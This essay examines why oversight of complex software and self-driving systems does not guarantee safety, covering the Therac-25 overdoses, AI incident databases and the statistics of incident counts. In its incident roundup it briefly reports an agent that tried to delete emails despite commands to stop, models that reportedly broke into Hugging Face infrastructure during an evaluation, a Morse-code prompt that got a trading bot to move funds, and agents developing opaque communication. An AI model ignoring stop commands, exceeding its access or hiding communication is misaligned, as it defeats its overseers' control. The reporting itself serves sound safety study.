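# Accidents in complex software and self-driving systems, and why oversight does not guarantee safety

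## What oversight consists of, and what a guarantee would require

Software controls radiotherapy machines, airliners, power grids and a growing number of cars. Oversight is the work that the people who build and run these systems do to keep them from hurting anyone. It consists of setting requirements, running tests, adding backups, watching the controls, applying for certificates, and investigating and fixing failures. Oversight can make a machine far safer, but accidents still happen, sometimes in systems that had passed every check. A safety guarantee is an assurance that a stated harm will not occur, which is stronger than evidence that the harm is rare.

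Most of what engineers know about such accidents comes from narrow systems, each built for one kind of task, such as driving or flight control. A general system is an AI system that people can use for many kinds of tasks without redesigning it. For example, the same language model can draft contracts and write software.

"Self-driving" covers two different arrangements. With driver assistance, the automation steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. A driverless system drives with no human at the wheel to take over.

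### Words for what goes wrong

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. John Thomas, in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual of hazard analysis, gives the example of a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. The release may kill nobody if the wind blows away from the city, but engineers can't control the wind and usually can't choose where the city is, so they must prevent the release itself. By the same reasoning, the hazard in driving is a vehicle too close to an obstacle. Brake failure is one possible cause, but a vehicle with perfect brakes can also get too close.

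A failure occurs when a system does not do what it was meant to do, whether or not harm follows. A fault is the flaw behind a failure, and it can lie dormant until a particular input or condition activates it. An accident is an unintended event that causes harm, and its severity is the amount of harm it causes, in deaths, injuries, money or people affected. An incident is an event recorded in a database because a system caused or nearly caused harm. Incidents include deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so an incident count can't be used as an accident count.

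### The layers of oversight

Oversight comes in layers, roughly in this order over the life of a system:

1. Engineers write requirements, which state what the system must do and under which conditions.
2. They test the system against those requirements, or prove mathematically that a program meets them.
3. They add backups, such as a second computer or an interlock, a device that keeps a machine from operating until the right conditions hold.
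4. A human supervisor (a pilot, a driver, a machine operator) watches the system at work and intervenes.
5. A regulator or other outside body examines the evidence and certifies the system, or at least allows its sale.
6. After an accident, investigators look for the causes and the maker repairs the system.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sorts much the same activities by purpose. Preventing and tolerating faults make a system able to work properly. Removing faults and forecasting how many remain are meant to justify confidence in that ability. These purposes overlap, because a test that finds a fault usually leads to a better system, but a test that finds nothing changes only what people believe about the system.

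### Three things people call "safe"

"Safe" can mean that a system will never fail in a harmful way, that somebody has shown its rate of harmful failures to be below a stated limit, or that it does what a written requirement says. Only the first is a guarantee, and regulators and engineers seldom claim it.

They usually claim a low rate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States, and its guidance to manufacturers on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may occur on the order of once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and about once in a billion hours for one that would kill several, usually with the loss of the aircraft. If all aircraft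 of one type flew 100 million hours in total, a failure condition exactly at the once-in-a-billion limit would occur 0.1 times on average. But the limit applies to each condition separately, so a hundred conditions at that limit would produce ten failures on average.

The FAA says that meeting these numerical limits supplies "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. It also tells designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however improbable, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. For complex, software-heavy systems, its guidance adds development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

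A US Department of Defense standard, quoted by Fairley, Pyster and Squires in *System Safety*, similarly aims for "acceptable risk" within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost. An FAA glossary (2000) describes acceptable risk as the risk that remains after controls are in place, once management has heard about it and had the chance to accept it. Neither the standard nor the glossary guarantees that harm will not happen.

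Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, also distrusts probability estimates. In *The Therac-25* (2017), she argues that nobody can put a probability on a specific software flaw, because anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could fix it. Her preferred model is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable observations, measurements and tests as evidence and bars predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the following 54 years, it lost no submarines in the programme. A before-and-after comparison can't separate SUBSAFE's effect from everything else that changed in those decades, but the drop is large, and it illustrates how oversight can work very well without guaranteeing safety.

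People easily mistake correctness for safety. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system can fail because it departs from its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. In the second case, the software passes its tests and still does the wrong thing. Leveson holds that almost all software-related accidents have come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

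A guarantee would therefore require three things. The requirements would have to rule out every state that could lead to the stated harm, in every environment the system might encounter. Someone would have to show that the system meets those requirements for every input and every order of events, on hardware that behaves as the analysis assumes. And the assumptions about people would have to hold for as long as the system is in use. Even the FAA's demand for "convincing evidence" that a catastrophic condition will not occur in service rests on the assumption that makers, crews and mechanics follow the approved procedures for building, flying and maintaining the aircraft.

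### The Therac-25

The best-documented case of all the layers failing in one machine is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Its maker, the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government files. Their account of how AECL developed the software is partly inference, because they had no detailed information about it from inside the company.

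The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which scanning magnets spread to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it made X-rays by firing a beam with roughly a hundred times the current at a target. A filter behind the target evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A rotating turntable carried the equipment for both modes. The hazard was that the powerful beam could fire while the turntable was in the wrong position.

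The first problem was the analysis that should have produced the safety requirements. In 1983 AECL drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to its possible causes, but left out software errors on the ground that testing had already reduced them. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either figure. One programmer had written the software over several years, in low-level assembly language and with very little documentation. Testing had been limited, though AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. Under questioning, the manager explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

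AECL had also removed hardware backups. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. The Therac-20 contained one of the same software faults, but its hardware kept the fault from causing a dangerous dose. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the Therac-25 accidents, he traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the treatment data, which set off the fault.

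A race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the timing of events, killed two men treated with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. After an operator typed in a prescription, the program spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that bend the beam. It should have checked for changes to the prescription throughout, but it stopped checking after the first of several short delays and so missed any later edit. Only a practised typist could enter "x" for X-rays, correct it to "e" for electrons and return to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. When that happened, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, while another left the beam settings as they were for X-rays. The software did not compare the two, and the screen showed the corrected entry.

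The operator at Tyler was experienced, and on 21 March 1986 she made this correction. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error, and the hospital had no document that explained it further. According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The intense beam had saturated the dose sensors, so the console reported only 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested. It also classed the stop as a "treatment pause", which the operator could clear with a single key. She pressed the key, and the beam struck the patient a second time as he was getting up to find help. She was behind shielding and could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Simulations after the accident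 suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

The operators had very little information to help them recognize an overdose. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

AECL thought so too. In June 1985, a physicist in Marietta, Georgia, whose patient had severe radiation burns, asked the company whether the machine could deliver an unscanned beam. Three days later, its engineers replied that it could not. The patient eventually lost a breast and the use of an arm. The next overdose was in July in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable and could not reproduce the fault, but it redesigned the switch mechanism and announced that safety had improved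 by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange striped burns that December, hospital staff cited that figure as a reason for not suspecting the machine. AECL wrote to them that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. After the first Tyler accident, an AECL engineer reportedly said again that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the hospital put it back into service.

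Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction, and a second man received a fatal dose. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, retraced her keystrokes with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them to type faster.

Certification had done little to prevent these accidents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required only that the maker notify it before sale and show that the product was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. Hospitals had no duty to report injuries at the time, and Leveson and Turner found that the FDA apparently did not learn of the Georgia case until after the Tyler accidents. Canada's radiation regulator did more. In November 1985 it asked AECL to add an independent interlock on the turntable and to make malfunctions end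 treatment rather than pause it. AECL did not install the interlock at that point, and only reduced the number of times an operator could resume treatment after a pause from five to three.

AECL repaired the machine in stages. In April 1986 it wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts so that nobody could use the key to edit a prescription. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, declared the machine defective and demanded a full plan of correction. The machines stayed in use while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts of the plan, and on 17 January 1987 a second software fault injured a patient in Yakima.

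During set-up the program repeated one routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at that moment. The beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for using a lamp to line up the patient, and a man whose prescription was 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He was already terminally ill, and died in April of complications related to the overdose.

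Disabling the cursor key did not protect against this. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the permanent changes planned after Tyler, still not installed nine months later, would have prevented the accident. That is plausible, since they included a circuit to shut off the beam independently of the software. On that account, the stopgap and the delay were to blame. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought that the counter had probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well. If so, the switch repair, which AECL had said improved safety by five orders of magnitude, had left the real fault in place for eighteen months.

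In February 1987 the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25. The final plan, that July, added the independent turntable sensor that a consultant had recommended after the 1985 Hamilton accident, and a hardware shutdown for the beam. Miller wrote that year that the FDA could not say "with absolute certainty" that all the software problems that could cause a wrong dose were gone, but the agency was confident that the new safety features would keep any that remained from causing a catastrophe.

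## How failures are collected, and what the collections contain

The maker of the Therac-25 could tell a hospital in Yakima that there had apparently been no earlier cases like the hospital's, because hospitals had no shared record of injuries to check. People were already starting to build such records for computers in general, and much later they built them for AI. Almost all of these collections start from news stories, so a failure gets in only if a reporter hears of it and an editor of the collection finds the time to enter it.

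### Early records of computer failures

The RISKS Digest, an online newsletter about the dangers of computers, began in August 1985, two months after the first Therac-25 overdose. According to Wired (1993), some members of the executive council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, wanted the society to condemn President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence plan as too risky. Others resisted, and as a compromise the ACM's president asked the computer scientist Peter Neumann to create a public forum on computer risks. Senki's *In Tribute to Peter G. Neumann (1932–2026)* credits Neumann with moderating every issue for more than forty years and collecting thousands of cases.

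An event qualified if it demonstrated a risk to the public from computers, whether or not anyone was harmed. Contributions had to be "relevant, sound, in good taste, objective" (RISKS Digest, 1993), and Neumann decided which ones were. *The RISKS Forum Mailing List*, an archive of the digest, holds 87 posts for 2020 and 23 for 2025. The number of posts depended on what readers sent in and how much time Neumann had, so the drop is not evidence that computers became safer. In *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (2015), an index to the cases, Neumann warned that many recent ones were missing because the index had become so laborious to maintain. The latest issue, number 91 of volume 34, came out on 12 April 2026. Neumann died that May, and in late August his friends and colleagues were still discussing how to carry on.

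The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied only deaths. *Computer-related accidental death* (MacKenzie, 1994) first had to define each word of its title, and "related" is harder to define than it looks. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), a book that reprints the study, describes the Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The radar of the Patriot defence system failed to track the missile, apparently because its software misrepresented the time by 0.0001 percent. Corrected software arrived a day late. Although the missile killed the soldiers, working software might have saved them, and MacKenzie attributes their deaths to a computer-system failure.

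MacKenzie sorted the causes into physical causes, software errors and human-computer interaction, dividing the last into medicine, the military, aviation, robots and other automated plants. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2009) writes in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* that coding errors appeared as causes only 3% of the time in MacKenzie's analysis of fatal accidents blamed on software, far behind problems with requirements and usability. That fits Leveson's view that flawed requirements cause most software-related accidents. MacKenzie also found that design faults alone rarely caused a death, because most cases had several causes. He considered his own data inadequate and called for systematic collection.

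The United States still had none fifteen years later. Jackson pointed out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, recorded every fatal crash, about 40,000 a year, while no agency was responsible for recording deaths related to software. The Food and Drug Administration had logged 30,000 deaths from medical-device failures in twenty years, but nobody could say how many involved software, and perhaps only one device failure in 40 reached the agency. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational safety, adds that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest, so a factory accident that injures one worker may never make the news.

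### A list for AI alone

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a timeline of 16 AI failures in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). His listed co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, seems to be a joke. The earliest failure is from 1959, when a program called the General Problem Solver failed to solve real-world problems. The 2016 entries include the death of a Tesla driver who was using Autopilot. The paper calls the Tesla a self-driving car, though Autopilot is driver assistance.

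They admitted a failure only if it met three rules:

- It was the first of its kind.
- Nobody caused it on purpose, by hacking or otherwise.
- It was a failure of the "intended intelligence", meaning a mistake in the ability that the designers were trying to build.

The last rule excludes the Therac-25, since nobody meant its software to be intelligent, but includes a champion-level Go program that lost a game. Under the same rule, the list omits early deaths caused by industrial robots. Yet it includes a robot that grabbed and killed a man at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, and it isn't obvious why that robot's intelligence was at fault when the earlier robots' was not. The rule on intent is just as hard to apply. The list includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive on Twitter after users deliberately fed it abuse.

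Counting only first occurrences affects the list most. After the Tesla death, no later death of the same kind could be added. The list therefore counts kinds of failure, and it grows when companies put AI to new uses. Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016, which the authors took as part of an exponential trend. They conceded that the list could grow almost without limit, because under the loosest definition any program with an "if statement" is AI and all its bugs are AI failures.

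In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2018) again presented and analysed reported AI failures, and described the work as a first attempt at a public data set of them.

### The AI Incident Database and its relatives

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database with the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies, because he thought companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. The database borrows from aviation, where investigators file accidents in a searchable archive, and from computer security, where each known flaw has a number that anyone can cite. McGregor (2021) writes in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that in aviation, a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them. The AI database uses "incident" for both harm and near misses.

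The AI Incident Database, now run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, opened with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. The public can submit cases for editors to review, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes. Several reports can share one incident number, so reports far outnumber incidents. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026.

A similar repository, AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), has a wider scope that includes job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

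The largest collection is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It relies heavily on software and groups news articles into events. In September 2026 it had about 17,000 "incidents and hazards" (different versions of the page give 17,048 and 17,629). The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which is looser than the engineer's sense of a dangerous state of a system. One entry that month was a warning about AI from China's minister of state security. Another, listed two days later, concerned AI agents that developed opaque ways of communicating in a simulation. Neither headline describes anyone being hurt. The OECD also publishes explanations of why an event qualifies, which it labels as AI-generated. Its total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, but the two aren't comparable because they count different things.

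MIT runs a tracker that takes all its events from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports and sorts them by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. According to MIT, the model agrees with expert consensus about as much as two human experts agree with each other. MIT cautions that patterns in the results are only indicative, because reporting is voluntary and the reports vary in quality.

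### From a headline to an entry

The first incident in the AI Incident Database shows how much the description of an event can change by the time it enters a collection. In May 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported criticism of inappropriate content on YouTube Kids, Google's video app for children. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cited the story in their timeline for the entry "Adult content filtering software failed to remove inappropriate content." The same episode appears to have become Incident 1, credited to Yampolskiy. McGregor describes it as YouTube Kids recommending inappropriate content, and offers it as a lesson for anyone designing a recommender system for children.

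So a complaint about an app was read first as the failure of a filter, and then as the failure of a recommender. Both readings are reasonable, but they would require different repairs. Someone also had to decide that the software was AI and that an unsuitable video counts as harm.

Editors next decide whether a new report describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that finds likely matches for them. The database also has a category for "variants", events whose causes, harms and systems resemble those of an earlier incident. But entries still differ in how many events they cover and how serious those events are, and a simple count gives every entry equal weight. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, share one entry, Incident 3. Another single entry covers Waymo robotaxis that drove into closed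 freeway construction zones in two states. Two delivery robots from different companies hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, and each has its own entry.

Editors must also choose a date, even for a failure that lasted years. Amazon reportedly developed an experimental hiring tool between 2014 and 2017 that allegedly ranked candidates with a gender bias. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page dates the incident to 10 August 2016. Most titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the editors usually rely on press accounts and lawsuits, and an entry does not mean that anyone has established the cause.

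### Three months of new entries

The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Daniel Atherton, who writes its regular roundups, grouped the entries by theme, but he warns in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that the groups do not measure how often each harm occurs.

| Theme | Entries | Example, as reported or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | A cloned voice in a fake kidnapping call |
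| Political and civic influence | 25 | Fake scenes of election candidates |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | Invented citations in court filings |
| Physical autonomy and robotics | 18 | A robotaxi swept into a waterway |
| Synthetic sexual imagery | 12 | Fake nude images of classmates |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | A poster falsely announcing an actor's death |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | A chatbot that reinforced a user's delusions |
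| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | An agent that tried to delete emails despite commands to stop |
| Public institutions and civil rights | 8 | An arrest after a false face match |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | Software that secretly scored job applicants |

Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. After reports of AI-generated media around its election, Atherton searched the local press, working backwards in time, for cases that foreign media had missed. Fourteen of the cases he found are in the political theme and make up more than half of it. They add to the record, but they are almost no evidence of whether Kosovo has more such cases than its neighbours, because a similar search in another small country might find as many.

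The dates can also mislead. Of the 18 entries on physical autonomy, only four have an incident date within the three months. Thirteen are older, some from as early as February 2023, and one has no date. The previous roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) also included Croatian videos from 2023 and 2024. A chart of entries by the month editors added them would mostly reflect the editors' activity rather than when the incidents happened.

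Those 18 entries are the relevant ones for a study of self-driving accidents, and they are varied. Eleven concern robotaxis: seven for Waymo, three for Zoox and one for the Chinese company Hellobike. Only one concerns driver assistance in a private car, a fatal crash into a home in Texas. The rest include delivery robots, a surgical navigation system, a naval vessel and an earthquake alert service that failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The robotaxi cases include cars hitting people, a Waymo reportedly obstructing an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and vandals smashing a stationary Waymo with a passenger inside.

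The 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity are no more uniform. Judging by their titles, three are about criminals who used AI for phishing, ransomware and breaking into a cloud account. Another three are about outsiders who exploited someone else's AI system or tried to. One outsider reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The remaining five are about systems that caused trouble without an outside attacker, including OpenAI models that reportedly broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

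Just over half of the batch, 76 of the 148 entries, falls under four themes that consist mainly of people using AI to deceive or abuse others: scams, political influence, sexual imagery, and privacy and reputation. The division between misuse and accidents is rough, since the political theme also contains plain errors, such as chatbots misidentifying a genuine photograph of a graveyard. Without the Kosovo entries, which came from one editor's search, the four themes' share would be 61 of 133, or slightly under half.

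The database as a whole gives firmer support for the claim that deliberate misuse now causes more incidents than system failure. MIT's classifier tagged about half of all incidents as intentional. The largest risk category is "malicious actors", which consists mostly of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and it is ahead of system safety, failures and limitations. The AI systems involved were most commonly used to generate deepfake videos. In incidents of deliberate misuse, the software often did exactly what its user wanted, so better testing against its requirements would not have prevented them. The total number of incidents could also rise entirely because of fraud, even if the systems themselves were becoming safer.

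### Crash reports that companies must file

Automated vehicles are the main exception to this dependence on the press, because US law requires companies to report crashes. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered makers and operators to report certain crashes in which a driverless system or driver assistance was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. An amendment in June 2025 gave them five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or sets off an airbag. Companies must also file monthly reports of lesser crashes that cause more than $1,000 of property damage, but only for driverless systems.

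In 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to report, within ten days, any collision that damages property, injures someone or kills someone. The rule doesn't cover driver assistance, so it doesn't require a report when a Tesla owner crashes while using Autopilot.

Mandatory reporting captures minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, but some selection effects remain. A robotaxi company watches its fleet closely and will learn of nearly every collision, while a carmaker may learn of a crash involving driver assistance only if the car transmits data or the owner complains. Makers of well-connected cars can therefore look worse than makers whose cars transmit no data. Two companies may report the same crash. When the regulator raises a reporting threshold, as NHTSA did for property damage in 2025, the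 number of reports can fall even if the number of crashes doesn't. The crash reports also don't include how many miles each fleet drove, so a company that doubles its fleet will tend to file twice as many reports even if its cars drive as well as before.

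## Whether failures are becoming more frequent and more severe

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker published a timeline of AI failures in 2016 and predicted that both failures and malicious uses of AI would "increase in frequency and severity proportionate to AIs' capability". Recorded incidents have multiplied since then, which is consistent with the forecast, but some of the increase must come from people using AI more and journalists writing about it more.

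The forecast that failures would become more frequent and more severe had little evidence behind it at the time. It rested on the timeline, whose entries cluster in 2015 and 2016, and on a general rule drawn from it: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." The rule is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how often failures occur. The timeline doesn't rate severity either, and its most serious entries are not the most recent. They include a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983 and the trillion-dollar "flash crash" of 2010, which the timeline blames on trading software, while the 2016 entries include minor failures such as a lost game of Go. The timeline also leaves out deliberate misuse, which the forecast includes.

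"Frequency" could mean the total number of failures or the number per use. If a technology is used a hundred times as often and becomes five times as reliable, the total number of failures rises twentyfold even though the number per use falls by 80 percent.

### The yearly counts

The most commonly cited figures come from the AI Incident Database and are republished in the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026) give 149 for 2023 in *The Watchtower Imperative* and present the series as an acceleration of documented harm. The yearly increase grew from 84 incidents to 129, but the percentage growth hardly changed (56%, then 55%). The OECD's automated monitor shows a similar climb, to a peak of 435 incidents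 in January 2026 alone.

These totals are provisional because editors keep adding old cases, and Stanford HAI warns that its figures may not match the database's latest ones. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) republishes the series and notes that incidents are probably undercounted, especially in regions with less media coverage. Late additions should raise the counts for the most recent years most, so they are unlikely to erase the increase. Media attention is a bigger problem for interpreting the increase. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Daniel Atherton of the database attributes part of the rise to closer press scrutiny.

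A survey of businesses by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey doesn't depend on press reports. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Organisations that had incidents therefore seem to have had more of them, possibly because they were using AI more.

The growth also differs by type. Using MIT's classification of the database, Booth found that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The number of these incidents may still have risen, because the yearly total of all incidents grew more than 3.6-fold over the same period. The number would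 have fallen only if the share had dropped by more than 72%.

### Why a count is not a risk

An incident count is the product of three quantities:

count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share reported

Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven. Only the second factor measures how dangerous a system is each time someone uses it. Here is an invented example, in which a company runs delivery robots on city pavements:

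| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1 million | 4 million | × 4 |
| Collisions per million miles | 100 | 50 | × 0.5 |
| Total collisions | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Share of collisions that reach a database | 20% | 30% | × 1.5 |
| Incidents in the database | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

The count triples while the risk per mile halves, so anyone who uses the count to measure that risk will wrongly conclude that it is rising. People on the pavements still have reason to complain, because the robots now hit them or their property twice as often as before.

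Reports of chatbots responding badly to users at risk of self-harm rose from 2024 to 2025, but the share of such conversations that went badly may have fallen. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often chatbots encouraged US users who sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of web traffic, the paper estimates that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which 2.4 million and 4 million went badly. If these estimates are right, the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, though the number rose by two-thirds.

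These estimates are rough because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot. After allowing for error, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had risen. The remaining cases were too close to call.

The method mostly fails for crime because attackers don't disclose how many attempts they make. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. The rate is therefore hardest to calculate for malicious use, which is the fastest-growing category.

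### Self-driving incidents compared with mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which researchers can check a record built from news reports against a better one. Companies that test the cars in California must report their miles as well as their collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports with 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated from July 2014 to February 2025. McGregor, the database's founder, was one of the researchers.

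The monthly numbers of collisions and incidents were only weakly correlated, which suggests that news coverage did not closely follow the collisions. From January 2019, when the comparison starts, the correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because news can lag behind events, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The correlation was highest at a lag of two months, at 0.199, but none of the shifts gave a statistically significant result.

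Abraham and colleagues then sorted every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once using the news-based incidents and once using the mandatory reports. The two results agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That is 13 matches instead of 8 over the 85 months they counted, although the dates they give span only 74. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the news-based database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month.

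The two records moved in opposite directions after October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month, and this fell to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, self-driving incidents were slightly more common in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The difference could easily be due to chance, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst of media coverage.

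For the four years from December 2020, the researchers could also calculate incidents per mile. They counted 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The monthly count was roughly flat, and the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. That decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, random variation would have produced a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The data are consistent with a falling, constant or even slightly rising rate. The rate is also crude because the miles are all from California but the incidents are not, and some incidents involve Tesla's driver assistance, which California's mileage reports don't cover.

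Over the whole decade, the number of reported incidents probably rose. A regression designed for counts, which suits such small numbers better than a straight-line fit, showed a rise of 44% for roughly every 37 months (p = 0.007). The straight-line fit showed no significant trend (p = 0.775). Abraham and colleagues say the two results can't be compared directly because the count regression puts time on a different scale, but rescaling time doesn't change a p-value, and the two slopes are about the same size.

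On that model, reported incidents grew about 3.5-fold over the decade. The researchers estimate that deployment grew about a hundredfold. For the danger per mile to have stayed the same, the share of incidents reaching the database would have had to fall almost thirtyfold. That share may well have fallen, since even minor bumps made the news when the cars were new, but a thirtyfold drop would be very large.

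Abraham and colleagues warn that, unless someone does the hard work of measuring how widely AI is used, incident reports will probably lead people to mistake its wider use for greater danger. They cite the AI Incident Database's blog, which declared in early 2026 that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* attributed the finding to a "study" in a headline.

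### When a few events hold most of the harm

Severity is harder to track than frequency because a few events can account for most of the harm. The AI Incident Database counts the two 737 MAX crashes as one entry, the same as a chatbot inventing a court case. A chart of deaths per year would spike with the crashes and then appear to show improvement, regardless of how other systems performed.

A common model for such harm is a power law, in which the chance that an event is worse than size x falls as x to the power −a. The smaller a is, the more of the total harm comes from rare, enormous events. If sizes start at 1, a record of n events should contain about n × x^(−a) events worse than x. The worst event will typically be near the size at which this number equals one. Solving n × x^(−a) = 1 gives

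x = n^(1/a)

If a is 1, a record ten times as long will have a worst event about ten times as bad. If a is 2, the worst event will be about three times as bad, and if a is 0.5, about a hundred times. In each case the worst event is worse because the longer record contains more events, not because the danger has increased. When a is 1 or less, even the average severity does not converge and tends to grow as the record gets longer.

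For the same reason, "the worst incident so far" is weak evidence that incidents are becoming more severe. Suppose ten years are equally dangerous and have equally many incidents. The chance that year k has the worst incident so far is 1/k, so on average about three of the ten years will have a new record, including the first (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 is about 2.9). Now suppose the number of incidents grows by 55% a year, as the counts did, while the typical incident stays equally severe. The yearly chance of a new record then levels off at about 35% instead of shrinking towards zero, so a new worst incident would occur roughly every three years for as long as the growth lasted.

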